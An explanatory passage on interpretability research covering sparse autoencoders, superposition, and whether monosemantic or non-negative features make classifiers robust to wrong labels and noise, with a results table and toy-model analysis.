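This error comes from ambiguity in the layer's activations, not from a flaw in the autoencoder. An input with true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activations, so no method could distinguish the two inputs using this layer alone.

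In another example, the autoencoder loses information that the layer has. Three concepts lie at 120 degrees to each other in a two-unit layer and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The layer's activations don't determine the exact strengths, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the activations unchanged. But they do determine the differences between the strengths, and strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would match the activations perfectly.

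Both problems disappear if only one concept is present at a time, and Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as concepts become extremely rare. When concepts are less rare, they propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors on units that mix many concepts, and report that this made the learned directions more monosemantic. Their results don't apply directly to the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, which have biases, separate encoder weights and a sparsity penalty, but the first example applies to any method.

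### Monosemantic features and robustness

Monosemantic features might also make a classifier more robust to bad data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on three versions of the features from their networks: the ordinary ones, those from an autoencoder, and those from the non-negative training method of Wang and colleagues. They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet-100, in per cent.

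| Features | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| Non-negative training | 66.8 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |

Even with 90% wrong labels, the correct label is the most common one for each class, so a classifier can learn from it if it doesn't fit the errors. At this level on CIFAR-100, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 35.4% to 38.0%, while non-negative training reached 45.0%. Without wrong labels, non-negative training was 1.8 points worse than ordinary training.

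The differences were smaller when the researchers added noise to the pictures instead. At the strongest level of one kind of noise, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 28.9% with ordinary features, 30.7% with the autoencoder and 33.3% with non-negative training.

In another experiment, they retrained whole networks with only 10% of the labelled pictures. Keeping the features non-negative lowered accuracy on the training pictures from 88.5% to 83.6% but raised it on new pictures from 49.2% to 52.9%. This suggests the constraint works by preventing the network from fitting its training data too closely.

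That could be an effect of sparsity rather than of clearer meanings. Both methods set many activations to zero, so each picture affects fewer of the classifier's weights. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need features that are equally sparse but differ in how consistent their meanings are.

The same problem affects an experiment with the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in a way that encouraged sparse activations. After training on film reviews, the model's average score for harmful responses was 3.53, compared with 7.90 after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.04 and 6.10 or slightly above. The researchers measured monosemanticity by the share of zero activations, so this result directly concerns sparsity.

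They also analysed a toy model with one unit and two concepts, each present with probability 0.8. A unit that stores the difference between the concepts separates two classes better when the labels are correct, but a unit that stores only one concept does better when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. But in the reconstruction model from the previous section, sharing a unit is better than ignoring a concept only if each concept is present with probability below 4/7. The analysis therefore doesn't cover the rare concepts for which superposition is most useful.
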